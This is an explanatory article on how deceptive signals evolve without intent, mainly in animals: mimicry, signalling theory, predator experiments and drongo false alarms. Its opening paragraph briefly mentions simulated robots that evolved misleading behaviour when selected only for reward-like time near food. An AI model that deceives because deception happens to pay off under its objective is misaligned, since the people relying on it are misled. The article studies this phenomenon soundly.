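# How deceptive signals evolve without intent in animals and robots

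## What counts as deception when nobody intends it?

Deception in animals occurs when one organism misleads another through its looks, sounds or behaviour, usually to its own advantage. In *Deception*, Artiga and Paternotte (2017) collect cases from insects to apes. Low-ranking tufted capuchin monkeys give false predator alarms, which distract the dominant monkeys and give the callers a chance at the food. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* copy the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. Researchers in Lausanne have also found misleading behaviour in simulated robots that they selected only for time spent near food.

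Philosophers have traditionally defined deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, point out that this definition excludes fireflies and butterflies, which are not sophisticated enough to have intentions about anyone's beliefs. Most biologists therefore leave intention out of the definition, but specifying exactly what should replace it is harder than it seems.

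### A harmless fly in a wasp's stripes

Many hoverflies have yellow and black stripes but no sting. This is Batesian mimicry, in which a harmless species (the mimic) resembles a harmful one (the model). The likeness is often poor. According to *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, body shape, flight and colour pattern easily identify many of these species as defenceless flies, but the stripes still protect them. In 1935 Mostler offered wasps, bees, bumblebees and their mimics to birds reared in a laboratory. The birds eagerly attacked them all at first, then learned to reject them, and after meeting a wasp they also avoided mimics that were fairly crude, at least to human eyes. *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry* (Baker, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) notes that people usually look at hoverflies from above, while a predator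 may come from the side or below and has a different visual system.

Stripes could spread through a population of brown flies living near wasps without any fly choosing them. Mutation and the reshuffling of genes produce new patterns in each generation, and a few flies have faint yellow bands. Birds that have experience of wasps hesitate a little more often before a banded fly than before a plain one, so banded flies live a little longer on average and leave more offspring, which inherit the bands. Biologists call success in leaving copies of one's genes "fitness."

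A small reproductive advantage is enough to make a rare pattern common. In an invented example, one fly in a hundred has bands, each fly inherits its pattern from one parent, and banded flies leave 10 per cent more offspring than plain ones. The ratio of banded to plain flies starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it reaches 1 to 1 after about 48 generations. A real advantage would not stay constant. *Selection for evasive mimicry imposed by an arthropod predator* states that mimics tend to gain protection especially when they are rare.

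The same process then acts among the banded flies, and those that look more like wasps do better. The process has no foresight. Bands spread because they already helped the flies that had them, so a poor likeness has to benefit the fly before a better one can evolve. Mostler's crude mimics matter because, if birds avoid even a rough copy, the early stages of mimicry can help the fly too.

### Senders, receivers and signals

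The sender (here the fly) produces a signal or cue, and the receiver (the bird) perceives it and responds. A cue is a feature or behaviour that informs others although neither evolution nor training shaped it for that purpose. For example, an owl can find a mouse by its rustling in dry leaves, but the rustling did not evolve to inform owls. Most biologists follow John Maynard Smith and David Harper in defining a signal as a feature or behaviour that evolved because of its effect on receivers, and that works because the receivers' response has evolved too.

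A wasp's stripes fit that definition well, but a hoverfly's fit it awkwardly. The hoverfly's stripes evolved because of their effect on birds, but birds avoid them because of wasps. Artiga and Paternotte argue that much deception involves no signal at all. The sea dragon, a relative of the seahorse, looks like seaweed, and it succeeds when other animals make no special response to it. Most writers still speak of the mimic's "signal".

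Functional deception misleads a receiver, benefits the sender, and persists because of that benefit, whatever the sender has in mind. In planned deception, the sender misleads a receiver because it has an idea of what the receiver will believe and tries to produce that belief. The two can overlap, since a person may plan a lie and also keep lying because lying benefits them.

For fieldwork, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?*, give three criteria for functional deception in communication:

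- The signal belongs to the sender's normal repertoire.
- The sender gives it out of context, so that the receiver is likely to misinterpret it.
- The receiver's typical response benefits the sender.

A monkey meets all three conditions if it gives an ordinary alarm call beside contested food when there is no danger, then eats while the others flee. The hardest condition to establish is that the call is out of context. Wang and colleagues concede that the call they studied might be a general alert or a distress call, and a scramble for food could be a proper context for either.

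The criteria also suit calls better than physical appearance. A hoverfly always has its stripes, and they are never an honest signal, so they count as out of context only in the sense that they are on a fly rather than a wasp. The criteria can also count mistakes as deception. A capuchin that mistakes a moving branch for a predator gives an alarm call out of context, and may well get some food as a result. Artiga and Paternotte class this as error, because such calls exist in the population due to the many times they did accompany predators. This is why the definition of functional deception includes a clause about persistence, which requires that the misleading be part of the reason the behaviour exists.

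Writers use "tactical deception" in different senses, so readers can infer little from the term alone about what an animal intends. Wang and colleagues treat it as another name for functional deception. Other writers reserve "tactical" for human-like manipulation or for deception within a species, and some use the frequency of tactical deception as a measure of social intelligence.

### Mitchell's four levels

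The psychologist Robert Mitchell proposed a finer division in 1986, according to what produces the deception:

1. The animal cannot do otherwise, because the deception is part of how it is built. Some butterflies have markings that suggest a head at the wrong end of the body, which helps them escape attacks. The hoverfly's stripes belong here.
2. The animal performs an inborn act when it registers another organism. The western hog-nosed snake, which is not venomous, behaves like a venomous snake towards a predator, and if that fails it feigns death and gives off a smell of decay.
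3. The animal has at least partly learned the behaviour by trial and error. Mitchell's example is a parent mockingbird that feigns injury and so draws a predator away from its young.
4. The animal takes account of what another believes. A candidate is Belle, a chimpanzee who alone knew where some food lay and who took to sitting on it until a greedy companion, Rock, was far away.

Only a sender that takes account of beliefs can plan a deception in the sense above. Belle may be such a sender, but she could instead have learned that she loses food when she uncovers it near Rock, without having any notion of what Rock believed. Separating these possibilities requires experiments.

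Like the hoverfly's mimicry, deception learned by trial and error doesn't require the sender to understand why its behaviour works. Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, treat evolution and learning as the same general kind of process, in which the consequences of a behaviour change the rule that produced it. The change happens across generations in evolution and within one lifetime in learning.

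### Is silence deception?

All the examples so far involve doing or displaying something. Falsification means producing a signal when the receiver's usual response to it is mistaken, as with a false alarm. Information suppression means reducing a signal or cue so that receivers learn less from it. For example, many birds and mammals call when they find food, but sometimes a finder keeps quiet.

The argument for counting silence as deception is that it can also change a receiver's expectations. To use invented numbers again, suppose a bird finds food on half its trips, calls on 80 per cent of the successful ones, and never calls otherwise. If it returns silent, the chance that it has found food drops from 1/2 to 1/6. A bird that stays silent after finding food therefore moves the flock's expectations away from the truth, as a false call would. The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats silence in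 such cases as another signal. Artiga and Paternotte's definition of deception includes traits whose function is to stop a receiver from acquiring information. They also want camouflage to count, as it does in much of biology and in ordinary speech.

By contrast, suppose that birds of some species never call when they find food. Silence then doesn't change what other birds expect, and the flock stays ignorant of the food. The philosophers Thomas Carson and James Mahon describe this as keeping someone in the dark or ignorant, which they distinguish from deceiving. Fallis and Lewis agree with them.

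Whether a signal counts as deceptive can depend on the definition used, as in a game that Skyrms devised and Fallis and Lewis illustrated with an imaginary species. Its females are terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic, in equal numbers. Terrestrial and amphibious females do best by mating on the beach, which is worth 10 to the female and 8 to the male. The male would do better to mate with a terrestrial female on dry land and with an amphibious one in the water, which is worth 10 to him and only 2 to her. So both types send the same signal, the aquatic females send another, and the male takes the senders of the shared signal to the beach. Skyrms calls the shared signal deceptive. Shea and colleagues call it strategic withholding, because the male never acts on anything false and gets 8, more than the 6.7 he could expect without signals.

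The sensible test seems to be whether receivers have come to expect a call. If they have, its absence can mislead them, so suppressing it can be functional deception. Otherwise, suppression only leaves them uninformed.

### How can a signal be false?

People can lie because words have agreed meanings that a speaker can misuse, but an insect's stripes have no agreed meaning. If stripes mean whatever they usually accompany, then where both wasps and hoverflies live, they mean "wasp or hoverfly", which is true every time. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a forum essay on the same puzzle, asks whether a mimic's signal still deceives receivers that already take mimics into account.

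To illustrate the disagreement, suppose that of every 100 insects a bird meets, 20 are wasps, 5 are hoverflies and 75 are plain flies, and that the bird expects these proportions. When it sees stripes, it can rule out plain flies, so the probability of a wasp rises from 20 to 80 per cent and that of a hoverfly from 5 to 20 per cent.

Skyrms, in his book *Signals* (2010), measures the information in a signal by how far it shifts such probabilities. For a signal M and a state of the world S, the amount is

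log₂ [ P(S given M) / P(S) ].

The stripes make both a wasp and a hoverfly four times as probable, so they carry 2 bits about each. Skyrms says a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Such a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it benefits them at the receiver's expense. When the insect is a hoverfly, the stripes have raised the probability of a wasp, the fly survives, and the bird misses a meal, so Skyrms counts this as deception.

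Fallis and Lewis agree with Skyrms that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that the sender benefits from sending, but they think his notion of "misleading" is far too broad. If a ball is under one of three cups and you find the third cup empty, the probability that the ball is under the first rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and so does the probability for the second. One of those two cups is also empty, so a false possibility has become more probable, which is misleading by Skyrms's definition. But you haven't been misled, because you have only learned that the ball isn't under the third cup. Fallis and Lewis propose that a signal misleads only if it leaves the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

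Fallis and Lewis object to how Skyrms measures benefit, which is by comparing the sender's payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. They construct a game in which a misleading signal earns the sender 4, against 0 if the receiver knew the truth, so the signal benefits the sender on Skyrms's measure. An uninformative signal would earn 12, however, and the average payoff in that state is 4.5, so selection makes the misleading signal rarer. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, raises a related worry that Skyrms's account counts some perfectly cooperative signalling as deceptive.

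By the accuracy test, the established hoverfly does not mislead the bird. Seeing the stripes raises the probability the bird gives to the insect being a hoverfly, which it is, from 5 to 20 per cent. Stripes did mislead when the mimicry was new, since birds had met them only on wasps. Once the birds' expectations have adjusted, the stripes only rule out plain flies, much as turning over the cup ruled out one hiding place. Fallis and Lewis accepted this conclusion about *Photuris* fireflies, though they admitted it was unwelcome. They later rejected it, and their paper *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver.

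Shea and colleagues had already suggested a way for a signal to be false. Besides the information a signal carries, they define its functional content. This is roughly the state of the world that sustains the signalling, because in that state the receiver's response leaves both sides better off than they would be without signals. In one of their examples, high-quality males always send a costly signal and low-quality males send it a third of the time. At equilibrium, half of the signals come from low-quality males, so a female who receives one can't rule out either kind of male. Females still respond half of the time, and matings with high-quality males sustain the signalling on both sides. The functional content is therefore "high quality", which is false whenever a low-quality male sends the signal.

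Avoiding a striped insect spares the bird a sting and the insect an attack if it is a wasp, but benefits only the insect if it is a hoverfly. Birds keep avoiding stripes because of the wasps, so under this theory the stripes mean "wasp". They are therefore false on a hoverfly, even if the birds' expectations match the actual proportions of wasps and hoverflies. The theory deals with one population of senders, but extending it to this case seems natural. It also has gaps, and its proponents acknowledge that, under their definition, there is no functional content at all in some games with costly signals.

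Artiga and Paternotte define deception by a trait's history instead. For them, a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection kept it. The heart's function is to pump blood, for example, because selection kept hearts for their pumping and not for their thumping. A trait is deceptive if its function is to misinform a receiver, or to keep the receiver from learning something, and it succeeds. *Deception as Mimicry* (Artiga and Paternotte, 2023) applies this idea to the dronefly, a hoverfly that resembles a honeybee. The function of its colours is to put a predator in the same state of mind as a real bee would, and such mimicry is deceptive when the content of that state is false. The wasp-striped hoverfly is deceptive in the same way.

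Artiga and Paternotte also drop the requirement that the sender benefit. Selection could favour an alarm call that misinforms relatives and harms the caller but saves the relatives' lives. They found no such cases in nature and had to invent them, so the requirement does little harm when describing actual animals. A more serious problem is that their 2017 definition deliberately leaves "misinformation" undefined. If it is defined by Fallis and Lewis's accuracy test, the established hoverfly no longer misinforms anyone and the old puzzle returns. Shea and colleagues' notion of functional content works better because it gives the stripes a definite content that can be false.

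Artiga and Paternotte treat a mutation that makes some senders misuse a signal as a kind of collective error until selection has preserved it for its misleading effect. This history-based view has the odd consequence that the first banded flies misled birds by accident, and only their descendants deceive them. The accuracy test gives nearly the opposite result, because the first flies mislead the birds while their descendants only leave the birds unsure.

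## How does mimicry deceive, and why do receivers keep responding to it?

A bird that avoids striped insects misses a safe meal each time the insect is a hoverfly, but the same habit keeps it away from wasps. Learning and evolution may therefore not eliminate the habit. Whether it benefits the bird overall depends on how many of the striped insects nearby are wasps, and on how bad a sting is compared with how good a meal a hoverfly is.

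Batesian mimicry is named after the naturalist Henry Bates, who proposed it in 1862. It involves a mimic, a model and a receiver, which Casey, Massey and Mishra (2020) call the dupe in *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*. Here the dupe is the bird, which loses meals. The wasp, as the model, loses too, because every harmless insect with stripes makes stripes a less reliable warning.

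In aggressive mimicry, the resemblance brings the receiver within reach of the mimic, or lets the mimic approach unopposed. The *Photuris* fireflies that eat *Photinus* males are the standard example. A *Photinus* male flashes in flight, and a female of his species answers from a perch after a characteristic delay. A hunting *Photuris* female gives the same answer. The male can't protect himself by ignoring all such answers, because he would then never mate.

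Brood parasites such as the common cuckoo lay their eggs in the nests of other birds, called hosts, which then raise the parasite's chick. Some cuckoos have the barred plumage and yellow eyes of a hawk, which can keep small birds from attacking them. They also lay eggs that resemble the host's, so the host may incubate them.

Müllerian mimicry looks like deceptive mimicry but is honest, because the two or more species that share a warning pattern are all harmful. Bees and wasps, for example, share black and yellow. A bird that has learned to avoid wasps also avoids bees, which saves the bird a sting and the bee an attack. Casey and colleagues describe this as perfect common interest between the senders and the receiver. Real cases can fall between honesty and deception, since a barely distasteful species that shares a wasp's colours gives birds less reason to avoid those colours.

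### When avoidance pays

Suppose that a share p of the animals bearing a warning pattern are harmful. Attacking a harmful one costs the receiver D, which covers pain, injury and the risk of death. Attacking a harmless one earns a meal worth F, and a receiver that spares it forgoes that meal. If the receiver can't tell the two apart, an attack earns on average

(1 − p)F − pD.

Avoidance earns nothing and costs nothing, so it is better whenever that sum is negative, which happens when pD is greater than (1 − p)F. Rearranged, avoidance pays when

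p > F / (F + D).

If a bird gains 1 from a meal and loses 20 from a sting, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. The bird should then avoid striped insects even if 95 of every 100 are harmless, because if it attacked all 100 it would gain 95 and lose 100. If it loses only 2 from a sting, the threshold rises to one third, and the bird should attack, because it would gain 95 and lose 10.

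Attacking becomes the better choice once there are more than D/F mimics for each model, or 20 hoverflies per wasp in the first case and 2 in the second. A very dangerous model can therefore protect many mimics. The receiver loses a meal each time it avoids a mimic, but it still does better than it would by attacking.

A male firefly faces the same calculation, except that for him responding is the risky choice. Suppose a mating is worth 1 to him and death is worth −4. Flying to an answering flash is worthwhile only if more than four fifths of such flashes come from real females, which means fewer than one *Photuris* impostor for every four genuine answers. With these invented numbers, an aggressive mimic that kills its victims has to be much rarer, relative to its model, than a hoverfly does.

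Receivers can acquire these responses through learning or inheritance, without calculating. A bird that gets stung learns to avoid stripes, and a predator that inherits a useful aversion leaves more offspring. Wagner, Kraker and colleagues (2026), in *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis*, studied learned avoidance in 25 Italian wall lizards, which ate fewer of the mimicking ants after experience with an unpalatable ant. Learning works less well with coral snakes because their venom can kill the predator. Endeavors, the research magazine of the University of North Carolina, mentions evidence that some predators avoid coral snake patterns from birth.

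The simple threshold leaves out two things that matter in practice, the first of which is other food. A bird surrounded by plain flies gives up very little by skipping a striped one, so F is small and the threshold is low. *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry* describes a simulation in which predators without alternative prey attack prey with warning colours, which weakens the protection that model and mimic share. When the predators have enough other food, they have little reason to test the warning.

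A receiver may also not know p. A bird that attacks striped insects too readily soon gets stung, but one that avoids them all never attacks a hoverfly, so it never learns that some are safe. It can go on avoiding stripes long after most of the wasps have gone.

### What happens as mimics spread

In the earlier example with 20 wasps and 5 hoverflies, 80 per cent of the striped insects are harmful. Even if a sting harms a bird only twice as much as a meal benefits it, birds do much better to avoid striped insects, and hoverflies do well. As hoverflies multiply, the harmful share, p, falls. It reaches one third at 40 hoverflies, and beyond that point birds do better to attack anything with stripes. Both hoverflies and wasps then lose their protection.

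This is frequency dependence, meaning that a strategy's benefit depends on how common it is. False warning colours work best when they are rare. In the simple model, protection disappears all at once when p crosses the threshold. Real predators differ in hunger and experience, so protection would probably fade gradually.

In Müllerian mimicry, by contrast, a pattern protects its bearers better when more harmful animals have it. *Crossing fitness valleys* describes an experiment with 5,360 dummy butterflies, in which predators attacked dummies with an unfamiliar pattern about twice as often as those with the warning patterns common in the area. A harmful butterfly with a new pattern would gain little protection from being harmful until the local birds had learned to avoid it.

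In simulations by Casey and colleagues, predators and prey settled on a pattern that meant "avoid" and kept to it when all the prey were toxic. When all the prey were harmless, no agreement lasted, because the predators kept shifting away from whatever the prey displayed. Adding harmless mimics to an established group of toxic species could destabilise the warning for the whole group. The simulations show that the reasoning is consistent, but they can't establish how quickly any of this would happen in nature, because the modellers had to choose the rates of mutation and learning.

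Frequency dependence has less support from field evidence than from theory. Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, counted harmless turtle-headed sea snakes near Noumea in New Caledonia for 18 years. The snakes come in black, banded and intermediate forms. Each form gained more new members in years when it was unusually rare and fewer when it was unusually common. Frequency dependence should produce this pattern, but the surveys did not count attacks, so the role of predators is an inference.

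In *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018) measured bird attacks on paper copies of two tropical butterflies, the presumably toxic model *Adelpha iphiclus* and its edible mimic *Adelpha serpa*. At one site in Costa Rica and one in Ecuador, they set out 500 copies of each species for four days and looked for beak marks in the plasticine bodies. In Costa Rica, where the two species are about equally common, birds attacked 30 copies of the model and 56 of the mimic. In Ecuador, where the model is much more common, they attacked 10 copies of the model and 9 of the mimic.

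The Costa Rican birds must have told the two apart, probably by a slight difference in the white of the wings. The threshold calculation assumed that receivers can't do this, but a small extension covers it. A bird that avoids everything with the pattern loses F on each mimic, so perfect discrimination would gain it an extra (1 − p)F per encounter. If the time or effort of looking closely reduces that gain by c, discrimination is worthwhile only when mimics are common enough that (1 − p)F is greater than c.

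The evidence from Ecuador is weaker. Birds there attacked only 56 copies, compared with 189 in Costa Rica, counting copies of two other butterflies in the experiment. With only 10 attacks on the model and 9 on the mimic, a real preference could easily go undetected. Finkbeiner and colleagues reply that the model received a similar share of all attacks at both sites, 18 per cent in Ecuador and 16 per cent in Costa Rica, whereas the mimic received 16 per cent in Ecuador and 30 per cent in Costa Rica. That helps, but the two forests may differ in other ways that affect the attacks.

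### Clay snakes with and without coral snakes

If a harmless animal's warning pattern protects it only because a dangerous animal has a similar one, the protection should disappear where the dangerous animal is absent. There p is zero, so avoiding the pattern doesn't benefit a predator, however large D is. Pfennig, Harcombe and Pfennig tested this in *Coral snake mimics are protected only when they occur with their model*, using kingsnakes, harmless snakes with the red, black and pale rings of venomous coral snakes. *Nature* published the full study in March 2001.

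The team made plasticine snakes on wire in three designs. One had a kingsnake's rings, one had the same colours in lengthwise stripes to check whether predators simply avoid bright colours, and one was plain brown. According to UT Austin's *Snakes faking dangerous colors are protected only in coral snake habitat* (2001), the team placed about 1,200 replicas at 40 sites, although Endeavors reports that Harcombe had to make 1,600. Coral snakes lived at 14 of the 24 sites in Arizona and 8 of the 16 in the Carolinas.

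At each spot the researchers fastened one replica of each design to something solid, so that a predator could choose among all three. They collected the replicas after about a month. Karin Pfennig then looked for tooth marks without knowing where any replica had been. If predators ignored the pattern, the ringed replicas should have received a third of the attacks.

Endeavors reports that ringed replicas received about 13 per cent of attacks in the part of Arizona where coral snakes live. Outside the coral snake's range, they received about 50 per cent in Arizona and 65 per cent in North Carolina. Attacks on ringed replicas also rose gradually towards the north and at higher altitudes, where coral snakes become rarer. Some of the Arizona sites with different results were only about three miles apart.

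Outside the coral snake's range, ringed snakes were attacked more often than chance would predict. The rings seemed to draw attacks there, perhaps because they are easier to see than plain brown. Rings therefore expose a harmless snake to a risk that is worthwhile only where coral snakes live. According to UT Austin's account, the results don't fully explain why ringed kingsnakes persist in places without coral snakes.

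The experiment's clay snakes didn't move or smell like snakes, and the forest sites probably kept hawks away, so the result mainly concerns foxes, raccoons, bears and other mammals. The sites also differed in ways that nobody could control. Still, it is hard to explain a reversal of preference in two regions, with a different pair of species in each, without the coral snakes. Davis Rabosky, Cox and colleagues (2016), in *Coral snakes predict the evolution of mimicry across New World snakes*, also linked the evolution of mimetic colours in harmless snakes to coral snakes, across all New World species.

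### Why poor likenesses survive

Many mimics are far from perfect copies. If predators attack poor mimics more often than good ones, selection should keep improving the likeness until no bird can see a difference. The threshold could explain why this hasn't happened, because it applies separately to each appearance a predator can recognise.

Suppose a blurred glimpse of stripes is ten times as likely to come from a hoverfly as from a wasp. If the two are equally common, one such glimpse in eleven comes from a wasp, so p is about 9 per cent. That is above the 5 per cent threshold for a sting with a harm of 20, so the bird should stay away even though the insect is probably a fly. If the harm is 2, the bird should attack. If there are four hoverflies for each wasp, p drops to about 2 per cent and the bird should attack in both cases. Crude mimics should therefore do well where the model is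 common or very harmful.

Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested how a model's harmfulness affects selection on its mimics, using people as the predators. Participants had to tell artificial models from mimics, and received either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration for "attacking" a model. As predicted, selection against imperfect mimics was weaker when the penalty was a shock.

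*Mimicry on the edge* (Harper and Pfennig, 2007) tested the role of the model's abundance with the scarlet kingsnake, which mimics the eastern coral snake. In museum and published records, the typical Florida county had one coral snake for each kingsnake, while the typical North Carolina county had no coral snakes. Yet the kingsnakes in North Carolina, at the edge of the coral snake's range, matched coral snakes more closely than Florida kingsnakes did in their proportions of red and black.

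Harper and Pfennig then put out 300 clay snakes in each state, divided equally among good mimics, poor mimics and plain brown snakes. In North Carolina, carnivores attacked 21 of the 300. On average, good mimics received 12.5 per cent of the attacks on each line of replicas, against 41 per cent for poor mimics and 47 per cent for brown snakes. Only good mimicry gave protection there, as the theory predicts.

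The Florida results don't support the other half of the prediction, that poor mimics are safe where the model is common. Predators attacked only nine replicas, too few for a useful statistical test. Harper and Pfennig stress that good and poor mimics each received half of the attacks. But that means predators attacked none of the brown replicas, so these few attacks give no sign that rings of either kind offered protection.

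*Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* reports experiments suggesting that birds, at least, can see the difference between a crude mimic and its model. The results count against another possible explanation for crude mimicry, which is that predators can't tell the two apart. Wild great tits learned that dishes marked with a printed fly held a mealworm and that dishes marked with a printed wasp were empty. After three weeks, 88 per cent of the first dishes they opened were fly dishes. The researchers then added dishes marked with prints intermediate between fly and wasp, all containing food. Within about ten days the birds distinguished every mimic from the wasp, including one that was 75 per cent wasp.

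The tits could view several prints together, had weeks to learn, and found only an empty dish when they chose wrongly, whereas a wild bird may get one quick look and risks being stung. In a second experiment, with other mimics that all lay on a line between two wasp species or beyond them, the birds became less choosy over about ten days, which suggests that the task had become too hard to be worth much effort. The tits' eyesight therefore limits how good mimicry could become, but its actual quality may depend more on how much a bird gains by looking more closely.

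Other predators are easier to fool. Praying mantises in the same study treated a print that was half wasp much like a full wasp, and jumping spiders did the same with a print that was 75 per cent wasp. A hoverfly that looks crude to a great tit, or to a person, may be good enough to fool the predators that catch most hoverflies.

Receivers sometimes keep responding after the danger has gone. Nobody has seen a coral snake in the Sandhills of North Carolina since 1960, but PBS's *How the Kingsnake Is Still Fooling Predators into Thinking It’s Venomous* describes how the scarlet kingsnakes there have become more accurate mimics since then. David Pfennig regards this as a puzzle. One possible explanation is that predators still have an aversion that evolved when coral snakes were present but rare, and that protects only close copies. An inherited response reflects the dangers that a predator's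 ancestors faced, so it can lag behind the actual value of p.

### The cuckoo's call and the drongo's attack

The male common cuckoo gives the familiar two-note call, but the female has a rapid bubbling one. York and Davies proposed that the female's call imitates a sparrowhawk and distracts hosts from their nests. A small bird that mistakes a cuckoo for a hawk may lose its brood, but one that mistakes a hawk for a cuckoo could be killed.

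Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Female Cuckoo Calls Deceive Their Hosts by Evoking Nest-Leaving Behavior*, played recordings to oriental reed warblers sitting on eggs at 22 nests in one Chinese wetland and 23 in another. At each nest, a speaker about a metre away played the calls of a female cuckoo, a male cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a dove in random order, for two minutes each. In both wetlands, the warblers left the nest significantly more often for the female cuckoo than for the male or the dove. Their responses to the female cuckoo and the sparrowhawk did not differ significantly.

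The results so far fit hawk mimicry, but at one of the wetlands the hawk's own call had no more effect than the dove's, and an imitation should not work where the original fails. The cuckoo's call also differs from the hawk's in pitch and shape, and it is much faster. Wang and colleagues therefore suggest that the fast rhythm alarms the warblers directly, and mention unpublished trials in which a slowed-down cuckoo call had no effect. If they are right, the call exploits a general sensitivity to rapid sounds without imitating a particular species.

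It is not certain that the call deceives the warblers. Wang and colleagues accept that the birds may have recognised a cuckoo and left to attack it or lead it away. The experiment also took place after the warblers had finished laying, because during laying they spend too little time on the nest to test. It shows that the call makes warblers leave the nest, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether this gives a cuckoo an unguarded nest.

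The African cuckoo also looks like a hawk, but it lays almost exclusively in the nests of the fork-tailed drongo, a bird that attacks hawks. *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* (Attwood, Lund and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in Zambia that placed painted, 3D-printed models of a cuckoo, a sparrowhawk and a dove about two metres from 93 drongo nests. The drongos dived at the cuckoo and the sparrowhawk to a similar degree, and largely left the dove alone. The researchers had to stop a later trial after two minutes because the drongos had knocked the head off the model hawk.

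The threshold can explain this. Confronting a real hawk evidently does a drongo little harm, so D is small. F is large, because a cuckoo hatchling throws the drongo's own eggs and chicks out of the nest. If F is 4 and D is 1, holding back is the better choice only when more than 80 per cent of hawk-like birds are hawks. Drongos' attacks on hawks and cuckoos generally declined after the egg stage, when the danger from cuckoos had passed, whereas their attacks on a rubber snake increased as the chicks grew. Attwood and colleagues suggest that drongos treat hawks more like cuckoos than like predators, which would be the opposite of the mistake that helps the cuckoo.

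Drongos' second defence is the distinctive colours and markings, or "signatures", on their eggs, which make a foreign egg easier to spot. Drongos at this site reject an estimated 94 per cent of cuckoo eggs, according to simulations based on field data. Hosts elsewhere vary widely in this ability. Wang and colleagues mention that barn swallows in China are good at rejecting foreign eggs, while those in Europe don't recognise them.

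The cuckoo depends on drongos even though they ignore its disguise and throw out most of its eggs. Attwood and colleagues think it benefits because the few eggs that get through are in nests that are more likely to survive. They estimate that about 20 per cent of drongo nests survive to fledging, compared with 14 per cent for tchagras and 10 per cent for bulbuls, which nest in similar places and didn't attack the hawk. They found too few cuckoo chicks to check whether the chicks share this advantage.

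## Why do false alarm calls keep working?

Fork-tailed drongos are birds that steal food with false alarm calls. In the Kalahari Desert, they follow birds and mammals that dig for prey, and they give alarm calls when a predator approaches. But sometimes, when one of these animals has found something good to eat, a drongo gives an alarm call even though there is no predator. The animal runs for cover, and the drongo flies down and takes the food.

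One might expect the drongo's victims to learn to ignore its alarm calls, as the villagers in Aesop's fable learned to ignore the boy who cried wolf.

The threshold for avoiding striped insects also applies to fleeing from alarms. Suppose a listener loses 500 units on average by ignoring a true alarm, because it may die, and 5 units in time and food by fleeing from a false one. Fleeing is then better when more than 5/505 of the calls, or about 1 per cent, are true. If one call in 100 is true, an animal that always flees loses 495 on the 99 false ones, while an animal that never flees loses 500 on the true one. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a listener that can't tell true calls from false ones may do best to keep fleeing even when most calls are false.

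*Monkeys crying wolf?* (Wheeler, 2009) cites earlier studies of great tits, shrike tanagers and antshrikes in which listeners regularly reacted to alarm calls even though false alarms could outnumber true ones.

### How drongos steal

*Deception by flexible alarm mimicry in an African bird* (Flower, Gribble and Ridley, 2014) reports 688 attempted thefts in 847.5 hours of watching 64 wild drongos with coloured leg rings. Drongos in this population spend over a quarter of their time following other species, including meerkats and pied babblers (birds that feed mostly on the ground). Stolen food makes up 23 per cent of the drongos' diet by weight.

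Drongos steal large prey that they couldn't catch themselves. According to Tom Flower's Cambridge thesis, *Food theft by deceptive alarm calls in the fork-tailed drongo*, stealing benefits them most in the morning and on cold days, when they find less food on their own. Drongos can also steal by attacking the owner. They tend to use a false alarm when the item is too small to be worth an attack, or when the owner is large and likely to defend it.

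A babbler that drops its food at a drongo's call might simply be giving way to a thief, since drongos sometimes use force. In work published in 2011, Flower tested whether the calls deceive. According to National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk*, he tracked 50 ringed drongos for eleven months, and about half of their thefts from meerkats and babblers involved a false alarm. He then played recordings to both species. The thesis reports that false alarms alerted them as effectively as alarms that drongos had given at approaching predators. The victims evidently couldn't tell from the sound alone that there was no danger.

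Researchers have recorded 51 types of call in drongos' false alarms, of which 6 are the drongo's own and 45 imitate the alarms of other species. Individual birds have between 9 and 32 types, with an average of 17. Drongos use only imitations in 42 per cent of false alarms, and combine imitations with their own alarms in another 27 per cent.

Flower and colleagues tested whether imitation makes a false alarm more effective. They gave a food item to each of 20 babblers in 10 groups and played four drongo calls, 20 minutes apart, about as often as drongos naturally give alarms. The calls were a non-alarm territory call, the drongo's own alarm, and imitations of a Cape glossy starling's alarm and a babbler's alarm. The researchers timed how long each babbler took to return to its food.

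Both imitations delayed the babblers longer than the drongo's own alarm did, and all three alarms delayed them longer than the territory call. A territory call also reveals that a drongo is nearby, so wariness of thieves can't fully explain the response to the alarms.

It made no difference whether the drongo imitated a babbler or a starling. This is a little surprising, because drongos seem to match their imitations to their victims. In 147 attempted thefts by 10 drongos, the birds imitated a species' alarm more often when stealing from that species than when stealing from others. Flower and colleagues suggest that starlings may be especially reliable callers, and that copying the victim could still be a good rule of thumb when how well each call works keeps changing with recent use. In either case, the false alarms depend on starlings and babblers giving true ones, just as a hoverfly's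 stripes depend on the existence of wasps.

### What happens when a drongo repeats itself

Animals often respond less and less to something that recurs without consequences, which biologists call habituation. In a second experiment, Flower and colleagues gave food to 22 babblers in 11 groups and played each babbler three alarms, again 20 minutes apart. Each bird had four of these sessions, with three days between them. In two sessions, all three calls were the same type, either the drongo's own alarm or its imitation of a starling's. In the other two, the third call switched to the other type.

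The babblers' interruptions had become shorter by the third call when the calls were all the same, but not when the third was different. This was true whichever call came first, so the recovery was not just because the starling imitation was more frightening. Getting used to one alarm had not weakened the babblers' response to the other.

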